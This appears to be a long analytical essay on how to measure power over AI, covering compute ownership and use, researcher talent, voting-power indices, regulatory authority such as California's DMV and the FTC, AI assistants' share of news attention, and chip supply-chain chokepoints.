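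| Counting rule | Who gets the 1,019,000 | What that actor can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Oracle | Who may rent the chips when the present contract ends |
| User | OpenAI | Which models to train and run on them |
| Host country | United States | Which laws the site has to follow |

Each of the three has some power over the chips, but the scope of that power, in Dahl's sense, differs. (A third company, Crusoe, built the site. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, gets no credit under any of the rules.) The arrangement is similar at OpenAI's other American sites in the same project, Stargate. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, SoftBank will own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the rest, and all will serve OpenAI.

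The three rules cause double counting only when a table mixes them. If a table ranks states and companies together and credits Oracle, OpenAI and the United States each with the same one million H100 equivalents, it counts three million, and the shares of the world total add up to more than 100 percent. Epoch AI's ownership data avoid this by crediting rented chips to the cloud company. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) similarly lists Nvidia chips by "owner/operator" and doesn't count tenants again.

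Counting compute by owner almost leaves out some of the most important AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, but they rank first and third by use among the five American developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

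| Developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

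The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google DeepMind's figure is less than a third of what its parent company owns, because Google rents out many of its chips and uses others for search and advertising. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents make up about 9 percent of all chips sold, but almost 15 percent of those running if only 12 million were. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers rather than to improving its models.

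Counting compute by who uses it is better for judging who can train the most capable models in the next year. Counting it by who owns it is better for judging who would still have chips if a contract ended. Contracts can quickly change who uses a lot of compute. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, one of its competitors. The chips kept the same owner and location, but a table of compute by user would have to move all of them from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

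The United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But a chip's owner is often based outside the country that hosts it. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* describes a site in Indonesia where Oracle has 84,000 H100 equivalents, reportedly in buildings leased from the data centre company DayOne. These chips would be listed under Indonesia in a table of host countries but under an American company in a table of owners. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* covers a DayOne site in Malaysia with an estimated 584,000 H100 equivalents, nearly as much compute as SpaceXAI used in total at the end of 2025. Nobody outside seems to know who owns those chips.

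China's position is uncertain for similar reasons. Its companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Smuggling probably involves at least tens of thousands of chips a year, but China would need millions to come close to the American companies. Rented chips could matter more in a measure of compute used rather than owned, but the estimate includes no figure for them.

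### Talent

Researchers are harder to count than chips because they vary more and can resign. A plain headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a major technique. One remedy is to count only people who publish at leading conferences such as NeurIPS, where reviewers reject most submissions, but this leaves out people whose employers keep their work secret.

Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and that the most capable models were the least transparent. China leads in AI publications and citations, but the United States produced more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30. The model count includes some double counting, because it credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors works at an institution.

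Migration of talent is a flow, and it can fall sharply while the stock stays high. The number of AI researchers and developers who move to the United States each year has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone. If 100 people moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and only 11 in the last one, so about half of the decline happened in a single year. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, so a score based on the stock will barely change for some time. Counts of moves based on published work also lag, because a move shows up only after the researcher publishes from the new address.

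Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. This partly reflects their universities and immigration rules, but a small country can rank high per head with few people, and power over AI depends more on the total number.

A national count also needs a rule for assigning researchers to countries. A researcher who grew up in India and works in London for Google DeepMind could count for India by origin, the United Kingdom by place of work, or the United States by employer. BCG's indicator, each country's share of the top 2,000 AI researchers, would change with the rule. Place of work matters most for a government that wants to recruit experts or control visas, while the company that employs the researchers benefits from their work. Origin matters less, unless the home country can persuade people to return.

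Pay is the closest thing to a market price for skill. When Meta tried to catch up in AI in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and, according to Epoch AI, promised "industry-leading levels of compute". High pay can reflect the employer's wealth as much as the researcher's ability, so a score that includes both pay and capital partly counts the same money twice.

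Zuckerberg had good reason to mention compute, because a researcher without it can't test many ideas. Suppose two labs each employ 500 researchers, and one has 100,000 H100 equivalents for experiments while the other has 10,000. That is 200 per researcher in the first lab and 20 in the second. If 100 people move from the second lab to the first, the compute available to each of them rises from 20 H100 equivalents to about 167, so each can run about eight times as many experiments. A headcount would include the move but not this increase.

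Universities show the same effect. They still employ many leading AI researchers, but in 2025 academia produced one notable model on its own and industry produced 87. Compute probably explains much of this gap, but many academics have also left for companies, and universities often pursue other kinds of research. Headcounts will become even less informative as AI systems are used more for research work.

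Skill also depends on colleagues. Training a large model takes specialists in data, hardware and software who have learned to work together, and much of what they know is about their own lab's tools and past mistakes. Ten researchers who leave a lab as a team may therefore be worth more to their new employer than ten equally good ones from ten different places, a difference that doesn't show up in a headcount.

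## Measuring authority and attention

Authority and attention depend on how other people respond, so they can't be measured as stocks the way cash or chips can. A regulator whose orders everyone ignored would have little authority, however many lawyers it employed. The better measures therefore estimate how much an outcome would change if one vote, one order or one news source were different.

### Voting power

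Authority is easiest to measure in a body that votes under written rules, such as a company's shareholders. An actor's share of the votes, the obvious indicator, can be badly misleading. Suppose three shareholders own 50, 49 and 1 percent of a company, and a motion needs more than half of the votes. The largest shareholder can pass a motion with the support of either of the others. Those two can't pass one without the largest, because together they have exactly 50 percent, so the owner of 49 percent can do no more than the owner of 1 percent.

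The American lawyer John Banzhaf published an index of voting power in 1965. Lionel Penrose had worked out the same idea in 1946. The index covers every coalition that can pass a motion and counts how often each voter is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose without that voter.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | 50 and 49 |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | 50 and 1 |
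| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | 50 only |

The largest shareholder is critical three times and the other two once each, for a total of five, so their Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in 1954. They considered every possible order of the voters and counted how often each voter is pivotal, meaning that their vote first takes the total past the threshold. The 50 percent owner is pivotal in four of the six orders and the other two owners in one each, so their shares of power are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The two indices often differ slightly like this, but both give the 49 percent and 1 percent owners equal power here.

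Banzhaf's count is closer to Dahl's definition of power as a difference between two probabilities. If the other two shareholders each decide by tossing a coin, a motion passes with probability 1/2 when the 49 percent owner votes for it and 1/4 when that owner votes against it, a difference of 1/4. The difference is also 1/4 for the 1 percent owner, but it is 3/4 for the 50 percent owner. Dividing each difference by the sum of all three, 5/4, gives the Banzhaf shares again.

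Luxembourg is the classic real case of a voter with votes but no power. In the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be critical only if the other members in favor had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each had an even number. It therefore had 6 percent of the votes but a Banzhaf share of zero. When the Community enlarged in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 2 out of 58, but its power rose above zero because it could be critical under the new vote allocation.

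The result depends on the exact rule. When the Council acted without a proposal from the European Commission, the 12 votes had to come from at least four states, so Luxembourg could be the fourth state alongside the three large ones. Where the treaty required unanimity, Luxembourg had a veto like every other member.

The indices are also useful for comparing seats with different rights. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each permanent member 0.196 and each elected member 0.0019, about a hundredth as much. An actor with more than half of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, scores 1 on both indices, and every other voter scores 0.

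The main objection to both indices is that they ignore what voters want. If the 1 percent owner in the example is the largest shareholder's daughter and always votes with her father, the two decide everything and the 49 percent owner has no power, yet the index still gives that owner 1/5. Treating votes as coin tosses is also unrealistic in large electorates. A million people tossing coins would typically produce a margin of about a thousand votes, or 0.1 percent, and few real elections are that close.

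Defenders reply that the indices are meant to describe the rules, not the people. Whoever writes a constitution doesn't know who will hold the seats in thirty years, and shareholders can sell to strangers. In Morriss's terms, the indices measure ability and leave out ableness. This is a good reply when the aim is to design fair rules, but a weaker one when rating particular actors this year, because the builder of the score usually knows something about who votes with whom and has no good reason to ignore it.

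### Formal and real authority

Most decisions about AI are not made by vote. An official who can stop a chip maker from exporting to a rival country has authority over part of a supply chain, but a voting index does not measure that authority. Researchers usually score it by reading the law and rating what it allows.

The best-known ratings are in the Regional Authority Index, which the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks built with several colleagues. It scores regional governments on ten dimensions, such as whether a region sets its own taxes and whether it can block constitutional changes, for a maximum total of 30. The coders work from constitutions and statutes and explain their decisions so that others can check them. A similar scale for AI regulators could score whether each one can demand information, test a model, impose a fine or stop a product, and whether it can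 do so without going to court first.

A scale of this kind measures formal authority, which is the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager has the right to choose between projects but may not know which are good. If the manager is informed, they choose the project they prefer. If only the subordinate is informed, the manager approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because their interests overlap enough to make that better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

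The same reasoning applies to a regulator and an AI company. Suppose the regulator has a 20 percent chance of understanding a safety question and the company has a 90 percent chance.

| Who understands the question | Probability | Whose choice prevails |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | 0.20 | The regulator's |
| Only the company | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | The company's |
| Neither | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | Nobody's |

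The regulator has all the formal authority but makes only a fifth of the decisions. This assumes that an uninformed regulator says yes. If it says no whenever it is unsure, its ignorance hurts the company, which then has to persuade it.

### Two regulators in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the DMV limit the size, location and speed of a company's fleet. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar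 incidents in May.

Within the scope of driverless rides on California freeways, the DMV's order cut the probability that Waymo would operate from close to 1 to close to 0. A count of resources would have ranked the DMV far below Alphabet, the parent company of Waymo and Google.

The effects outside California are harder to attribute. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped them in all five, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo may have been anticipating action by other regulators, or decided for itself that the cars weren't safe enough. It had also paused freeway rides in May, during a recall. A score that credited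 the DMV with the pause in all five areas would probably overstate its power, but one that counted only California could miss some of its influence.

The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo knows its software far better than the DMV does, so in Aghion and Tirole's model it would have much of the real authority. But here the DMV can leave the ban in place if it is unsure. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that California's rules also let the DMV decide what counts as a sufficient application for a testing permit, and that they don't define the "unreasonable risk" for which a company can lose its permit.

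The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, is in the opposite position, because AI companies can keep selling their models unless it builds a case against them. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to 50 pages and that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

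In consumer protection cases, the agency can use only civil investigative demands, according to a memo by the FTC (2025), although news reports called the demands subpoenas. Civil investigative demands can also require written answers. A company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel a demand. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC says that recipients generally cooperate, but it petitioned a court to enforce a demand against Stephen Bannon, a former vice president of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

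The FTC can get documents from a company much more easily than it can make the company change a product. To force a change, it has to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A contested case can go before an administrative judge, then the full Commission, then an appeals court, although the FTC can also ask a court directly for an injunction.

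| | California DMV and Waymo | FTC and AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Where it has authority | California | The whole United States |
| What it did | Barred driverless cars from freeways | Demanded documents and testimony |
| Need for a court | None before the ban took effect | To enforce a demand that a company refuses |
| If the regulator stays unsure | The ban continues | The companies keep selling their models |
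| Visible effect on the product | Freeway rides stopped | None yet |

Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is weak evidence of the FTC's power, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies doing so have good reason to list every risk. The documents themselves may matter more. If they raised the regulator's chance of understanding a safety question from 20 to 60 percent in the example above, its share of the decisions would also rise to 60 percent, and the company's would fall from 72 to 36 percent. A scale of formal authority would show no change, because the law would be the same.

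### Attention share

Attention gives an actor power only if it changes what people believe or do. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) therefore defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so Prat calculates an upper bound, the most an owner could achieve under worst-case assumptions.

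Each person's attention is divided equally among the news sources they follow, so someone who follows four sources gives each a quarter. A source's attention share, *a*, is the average of these fractions over all voters, counting zero for those who don't follow it. Its reach is the share of voters who follow it at all. *Media Power* (Prat 2015), an earlier version of the article, illustrates the difference with ten equal groups of voters and seven sources, two of which are enough to show how it works.

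| | Television channel | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 30% | 50% |
| Followers | Two groups that follow nothing else, one that follows one other source | Three groups that follow two other sources, two that follow three others |
| Attention share | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 3 × 0.033 + 2 × 0.025 = 0.15 |
| Power | 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33 | 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.18 |

The last row uses Prat's formula:

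power = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 1

The formula assumes that an owner wants candidate A to win and reports only news that favours A. It also assumes that every voter remembers and believes a single news item, and that nobody switches to another source. Candidate B is better and would get a share *s* of the votes if all reporting were honest. Only the honest sources, with 1 − *a* of the attention, carry news that favours B, so B's share falls to (1 − *a*) × *s*. A wins if this is below one half, which happens when *s* is below 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − *a*)). For the television channel, that limit is 2/3, so its owner could defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won by 67 to 33. The formula gives this margin of 33 points directly.

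The channel reaches fewer people than the website but has nearly twice the power, because most of its audience gets its news from no other source. The order reverses in another version of the worst case, where some groups of voters remember far more news than others. There the website scores 0.50 and the channel 0.43. When Prat applied both versions to American survey data, however, the rankings were almost identical.

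An owner's power also grows faster than its attention share. If one owner bought both sources, its attention share would be 0.40 and its power 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, more than the sources' combined 0.51 under separate owners. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat proposes using attention share to review media mergers, partly for this reason. By Prat's formula, News Corp, which then owned Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, could have overturned a margin of 22 points in 2012, even though American media was fairly competitive by standard measures of market concentration. The danger may not show up in those measures because they are calculated separately for television, newspapers and websites.

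That figure assumes that every voter believes whatever the news reports. If a share *b* of voters is immune to slanted news, (1 − *b*) × *a* replaces *a* in the formula. Prat's calibration, based partly on a study of how Fox News affected votes, treats 91 percent of voters as immune. The television channel's power then falls from 33 points to about 2, because 0.09 × 0.25 is 0.0225. Even so, News Corp would have had a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election.

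There is little evidence for any single value of *b*. The Fox News study found a significant effect, but a study of American newspapers from 1869 to 2004 ruled out even moderate effects. Columbia Business School reports that Patrick Kennedy and Prat studied 36 countries and found that each had at least one media organisation with an attention share of 8 percent or more. If no voter in those countries would change their mind, all these organisations would have zero power.

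### How much attention AI assistants have

AI assistants are among the most widely used products in the world, but their ranking depends heavily on the indicator. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) reports audience estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) gives modelled website visits for June 2026, excluding use through mobile apps.

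| Assistant | Users | Market share | Web visits in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 5.3 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | 662 million | 27.7% | 1.1 billion |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 245 million | 10.3% | 968 million |

Gemini has 60 percent as many users as ChatGPT but only about 21 percent as many web visits. Claude has little more than a third as many users as Gemini but almost as many visits. This may be partly because Claude's users return more often and partly because many people use Gemini on their phones, where Voronoi doesn't count them. An attention score could reasonably put Claude close to Gemini or far behind it, depending on whether it measures visits or users.

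The market shares are apparently fractions of all the assistants' audiences added together, since dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is therefore counted twice, whereas Prat's method would split that person's attention between the two.

Shares and totals can also move in opposite directions. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had lost its majority, although it had more than a billion monthly users. A month later, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that it was nearing a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's internal data. Weekly counts are stricter because a monthly count includes people who opened the app once and never came back.

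Comparable figures for time spent with the three assistants are scarce and hard to interpret, although time seems a better indicator than users or visits. A programmer may leave an assistant working for an hour while doing something else. A good assistant may also answer in ten seconds a question that a bad one takes five minutes to get right, so more time does not always mean a stronger hold on the user.

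The relevant measure for political power is how much of people's news comes from AI assistants, which is far less than their total use of assistants. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report found in 2025 that 7 percent of people surveyed across 48 countries used AI chatbots for news each week. The figure has probably risen since, but it is enough for a rough calculation. If each of those people also followed four other news sources, chatbots would have a combined attention share of 0.07 ÷ 5 = 0.014, and someone who owned all of them could overturn a margin of at most 1.4 points. If the same people dropped their other sources, the bound would rise to 7.5 points, even though the number of users hadn't changed.

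It is also unclear who should be credited with this attention. When an assistant summarises a newspaper article, the newspaper chose the facts and the developer influenced which of them the reader sees. Prat had the same difficulty with Google News and treated it as a separate source, because Google could adjust its algorithm to favour some stories. The case for counting assistants separately is stronger, because they rewrite the news as well as select it. A table that credited both the newspaper and the assistant in full would count the same reader twice, as with the chips in Abilene.

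Even a correct attention share doesn't measure persuasion. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* notes that ChatGPT passed this mark as public sentiment towards AI was getting worse. Much of what people ask an assistant, such as how to fix a spreadsheet, gives its developer little chance to influence their politics. But an assistant, unlike a newspaper, can respond to a particular reader's doubts, and people who accept its first answer may never see another view. Prat's equal division of attention could therefore understate an assistant's power. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups differently slanted answers and compare their votes or beliefs afterwards.

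## Measuring control of supply chain chokepoints

A supplier has power over its customers if it can refuse to sell to them and they can't get what they need anywhere else. Size alone doesn't give it this power. A company that bakes most of a city's bread can't dictate terms to restaurants, because they could bake their own. But some inputs to advanced chips come from a single company, and a customer that lost access to one could need years to replace it.

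A chokepoint is an input that meets four conditions:

- Need: buyers would suffer a serious loss without it.
- Concentration: one actor, or a group small enough to act together, controls most of the supply.
- Slow substitution: buyers can't switch to another supplier or another input before the loss hurts them.
- Ability to deny: the supplier, or a government with authority over it, can stop deliveries in law and in practice.

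Economists' definitions of a choke point tend to leave out whether a country can actually deny access to the input. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, call an input a choke point if a powerful country controls a dominant share of it in the target's economy and alternatives are hard to find. Their *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) adds that strategic inputs are widely used and valuable to buyers. Both works assume the country can already coordinate threats by its companies and its partners abroad, but governments sometimes lack the legal power to do so or need the help of allies.

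### Six inputs

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Manufacturers need them to mass-produce the most advanced processors, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide based on data from about 2021. The next best machines are deep ultraviolet scanners. ASML makes 91 percent of the most capable type, and Japan's Nikon makes the rest. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has reportedly used such machines to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones, so a company without EUV falls behind but can still produce chips. The Netherlands and Japan both restrict exports of these scanners. EUV meets all four conditions, although the Dutch government holds much of the ability to deny access.

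TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. It took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). That share was a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent. The 72.5 percent figure includes old and simple chips, so it understates TSMC's hold on AI chips, nearly all of which it makes. Customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity on two of its most advanced generations, and moving a chip to another foundry usually means redesigning part of it.

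High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit close to an AI processor and feed it data. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent (figures are rounded). *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter and long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Buyers would be unlikely to accept prices that allow such a margin if they could easily go elsewhere. But the agreements also make it harder for SK hynix to turn a customer away, and it competes with Samsung and Micron. HBM is therefore more clearly a chokepoint held by South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung are based, than by any one company.

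Chip designers need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and Lin puts the American share of it at 96 percent, which is higher than TSMC's share. China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all design significant numbers of chips. The United States could probably slow a rival's chip designers by cutting off the software, but not stop them. Software is easier to transfer than a machine the size of a bus, and a customer that already has a copy may be able to keep using it for a while without updates.

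About 90 percent of rare earth refineries are in China, according to *Where is the chokepoint?*, a paper from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies (Inomata, Hisamitsu and colleagues, 2026). Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and other products. Other countries have ore, but refineries take years to plan and build. The Chinese government has also blocked exports before. Refined rare earths therefore meet all four conditions.

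Japan has an 88 percent share of wafer handlers, the equipment that moves silicon discs around a factory, but they are not a chokepoint because they fail the condition of slow substitution. Lin notes that they are relatively simple, and that companies in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China already make them and could probably expand. If Japan stopped exporting them, its customers would face delays and higher prices for a time.

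| Input | Largest share | Could buyers switch soon? | Who could cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML, 100% | No, though older scanners do part of the job | Dutch government |
| Foundry services | TSMC, 72.5% | Not for the most advanced chips | TSMC, or a government with authority over it |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, 50% | Only if Samsung or Micron has spare capacity | South Korea, more easily than one company |
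| Chip design software | US companies, 96% | Not fully, but existing copies may keep working | US government |
| Refined rare earths | China, about 90% of refineries | No | Chinese government |
| Wafer handlers | Japan, 88% | Probably | Japanese government, to little effect |

### Market share and the HHI

Most scores use market share to measure chokepoint control, either directly or through the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares:

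HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, runs from near 0, when there are many small suppliers, to 1, when there is only one. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. Ten equal suppliers give an HHI of 0.10, while one supplier with 91 percent of the market and nine with 1 percent each give 0.83.

The economist Albert Hirschman devised the index to study the power of nations, though economics students learn it as a measure of competition between companies. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman saw that trade can benefit both sides and still leave one far more dependent than the other. A small country that sells most of its exports to one great power has much to lose if that power stops buying, so he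 wanted to measure how concentrated each country's trade was.

For foundries in the second quarter of 2026, Evertiq's figures give an HHI of about 0.54:

0.725² + 0.059² + 0.054² + 0.039² + … ≈ 0.54

TSMC alone contributes 0.526 of this, so the index gives almost no information beyond TSMC's market share. It is more informative about HBM, where all three suppliers are large. The HHI there was about 0.42 in the first quarter of 2026, when SK hynix had 58 percent and the other two had 21 percent each, and fell to about 0.39 in the second quarter.

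The result depends heavily on what counts as one supplier. If SK hynix and Samsung are counted together as South Korea, the HHI for this kind of memory rises from 0.39 to about 0.7. The company figure is better for predicting prices, because the two companies compete for orders, while the country figure is better for judging what the South Korean government could do.

Measured concentration also depends on how the builder defines the market. HBM is one kind of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports third-quarter shares for DRAM as a whole of 37.8 percent for Samsung, 28.7 percent for SK hynix and 20.6 percent for Micron, which give an HHI of only about 0.27. A company that needs memory for AI processors can't use ordinary DRAM instead, so the HBM market is the right one for an AI power score.

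Shares can shift quickly even in a concentrated market. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, by $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The estimate is uncertain because it relies on regional export statistics. If it is right, a score that assigns the chokepoint to the company with the most revenue would have switched from SK hynix in spring to Samsung by autumn, even though buyers depended on the same two companies throughout.

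The HHI measures only concentration, so it wrongly ranks wafer handlers as a tighter chokepoint than foundries. Japan's 88 percent share of the wafer handler market means an HHI of at least 0.77, compared with 0.62 for foundries, with companies grouped by country in both cases.

### Import-dependence screens

A screen checks a long list of products and flags those that exceed fixed thresholds. The European Commission published one in 2021 that covers more than 5,000 products and flags a product only if it exceeds the thresholds in all three tests. Suppose the European Union buys €900 million of a chemical from outside each year, 60 percent from China, 30 percent from Japan and 10 percent from the United States. EU members also buy €300 million of it from one another, and their total exports, including those to one another, are worth €500 million.

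| What the test measures | Calculation | Threshold | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of imports from outside the EU (HHI) | 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Share of outside suppliers in all EU imports | 900 ÷ (900 + 300) = 0.75 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Imports from outside compared with EU exports | 900 ÷ 500 = 1.8 | 1 | Yes |

The comparison with exports is a rough test of substitution. If European companies export more of the chemical than Europe buys from outside, they could in principle sell it at home instead. The test improves on the HHI, which does not measure what the buyer can make. The Commission then considered need by keeping only the 137 products in sectors it judged sensitive, such as health and energy-intensive industry.

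Thresholds make a screen easy to use but crude, since an HHI of 0.39 passes and one of 0.41 fails. A single supplier with 64 percent of imports is enough to exceed the threshold. The export comparison measures how much Europe sells, but not how fast it could produce more or whether its products could replace the imported ones.

Customs data also cover only goods, which is a more serious problem for a score of power over AI. The screen can't flag American chip design software, cloud computing or payment services, however much Europe depends on them. It also credits each product to a single country of origin. If a Vietnamese factory assembles a laptop mostly from Chinese parts, the laptop counts as Vietnamese, and the buyer's dependence on China does not appear.

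### Following the supply chain

Network measures trace these indirect links. Inomata and colleagues build theirs from FactSet, a commercial database that covers 617,245 companies and more than 2.3 million relationships between them. FactSet seldom records how much one company buys from another, so they estimate the missing amounts from input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If a car parts company buys from a chip maker, the link between them gets the weight that the tables give for those two industries.

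The Risk Exposure Score of one company to another is the product of the weights along each path that connects them, added up over all paths. In the paper's example, a US carmaker depends indirectly on a Chinese chip maker that sells to a Korean electronics company. The Korean company's products reach a US parts maker either directly or through another Korean supplier, and the parts maker supplies the carmaker.

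| Path from the Chinese chip maker | Korean company independent | Chip maker controls Korean company |
|---|---|---|
| Through both Korean companies and the US parts maker | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.014 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.028 |
| Through the first Korean company and the US parts maker | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.020 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 |
| **Risk Exposure Score** | **0.034** | **0.068** |

If the chip maker owns the first Korean company, it controls everything that company sells, so the 0.5 weight between them no longer applies and the score doubles. A customs screen would classify the Korean company's products as Korean whether or not the chip maker owned it.

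The method can also show where a dependence lies. Inomata and colleagues applied it to Nexperia, a Dutch chip company with a Chinese owner, whose factory in China stopped exporting in late 2025. They found 104,303 paths from Nexperia's Chinese operation to Volkswagen's US company, but 98 percent of the exposure came through just two, both of which run through the same Chinese supplier of car parts. Volkswagen could therefore reduce most of the measured risk by addressing its dependence on that supplier. Toyota's Kentucky operation had its exposure spread over more paths.

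Volkswagen's total score is only about 0.00002 because the chips are a tiny part of the cost of a car. But a shortage of a cheap chip can still stop a production line if the car won't run without it. Because the score weights inputs by cost, it can miss how much a buyer needs an input and whether another could replace it. Inomata and colleagues say that their results are not suited to judging absolute magnitudes and that the method still has to include substitutability.

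By this measure, about 65 percent of TSMC's exposure to suppliers of chipmaking equipment lies within Taiwan. But TSMC can only buy EUV scanners from ASML, a Dutch company. The figure may be high partly because the data place a foreign company's subsidiary in the country where it operates, so a scanner sold through an office in Taiwan could count as Taiwanese. The weights also come from industry averages, which treat a machine with no substitute like any other piece of equipment. A power score that used the 65 percent figure would greatly underrate the Netherlands.

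The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) tries to estimate from trade patterns how hard a country is to replace. It combines network analysis with machine learning to look for countries that strongly affect trade in microelectronics materials and have unusual export patterns, on the assumption that a country with an unusual role is harder to replace. It identifies the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan.

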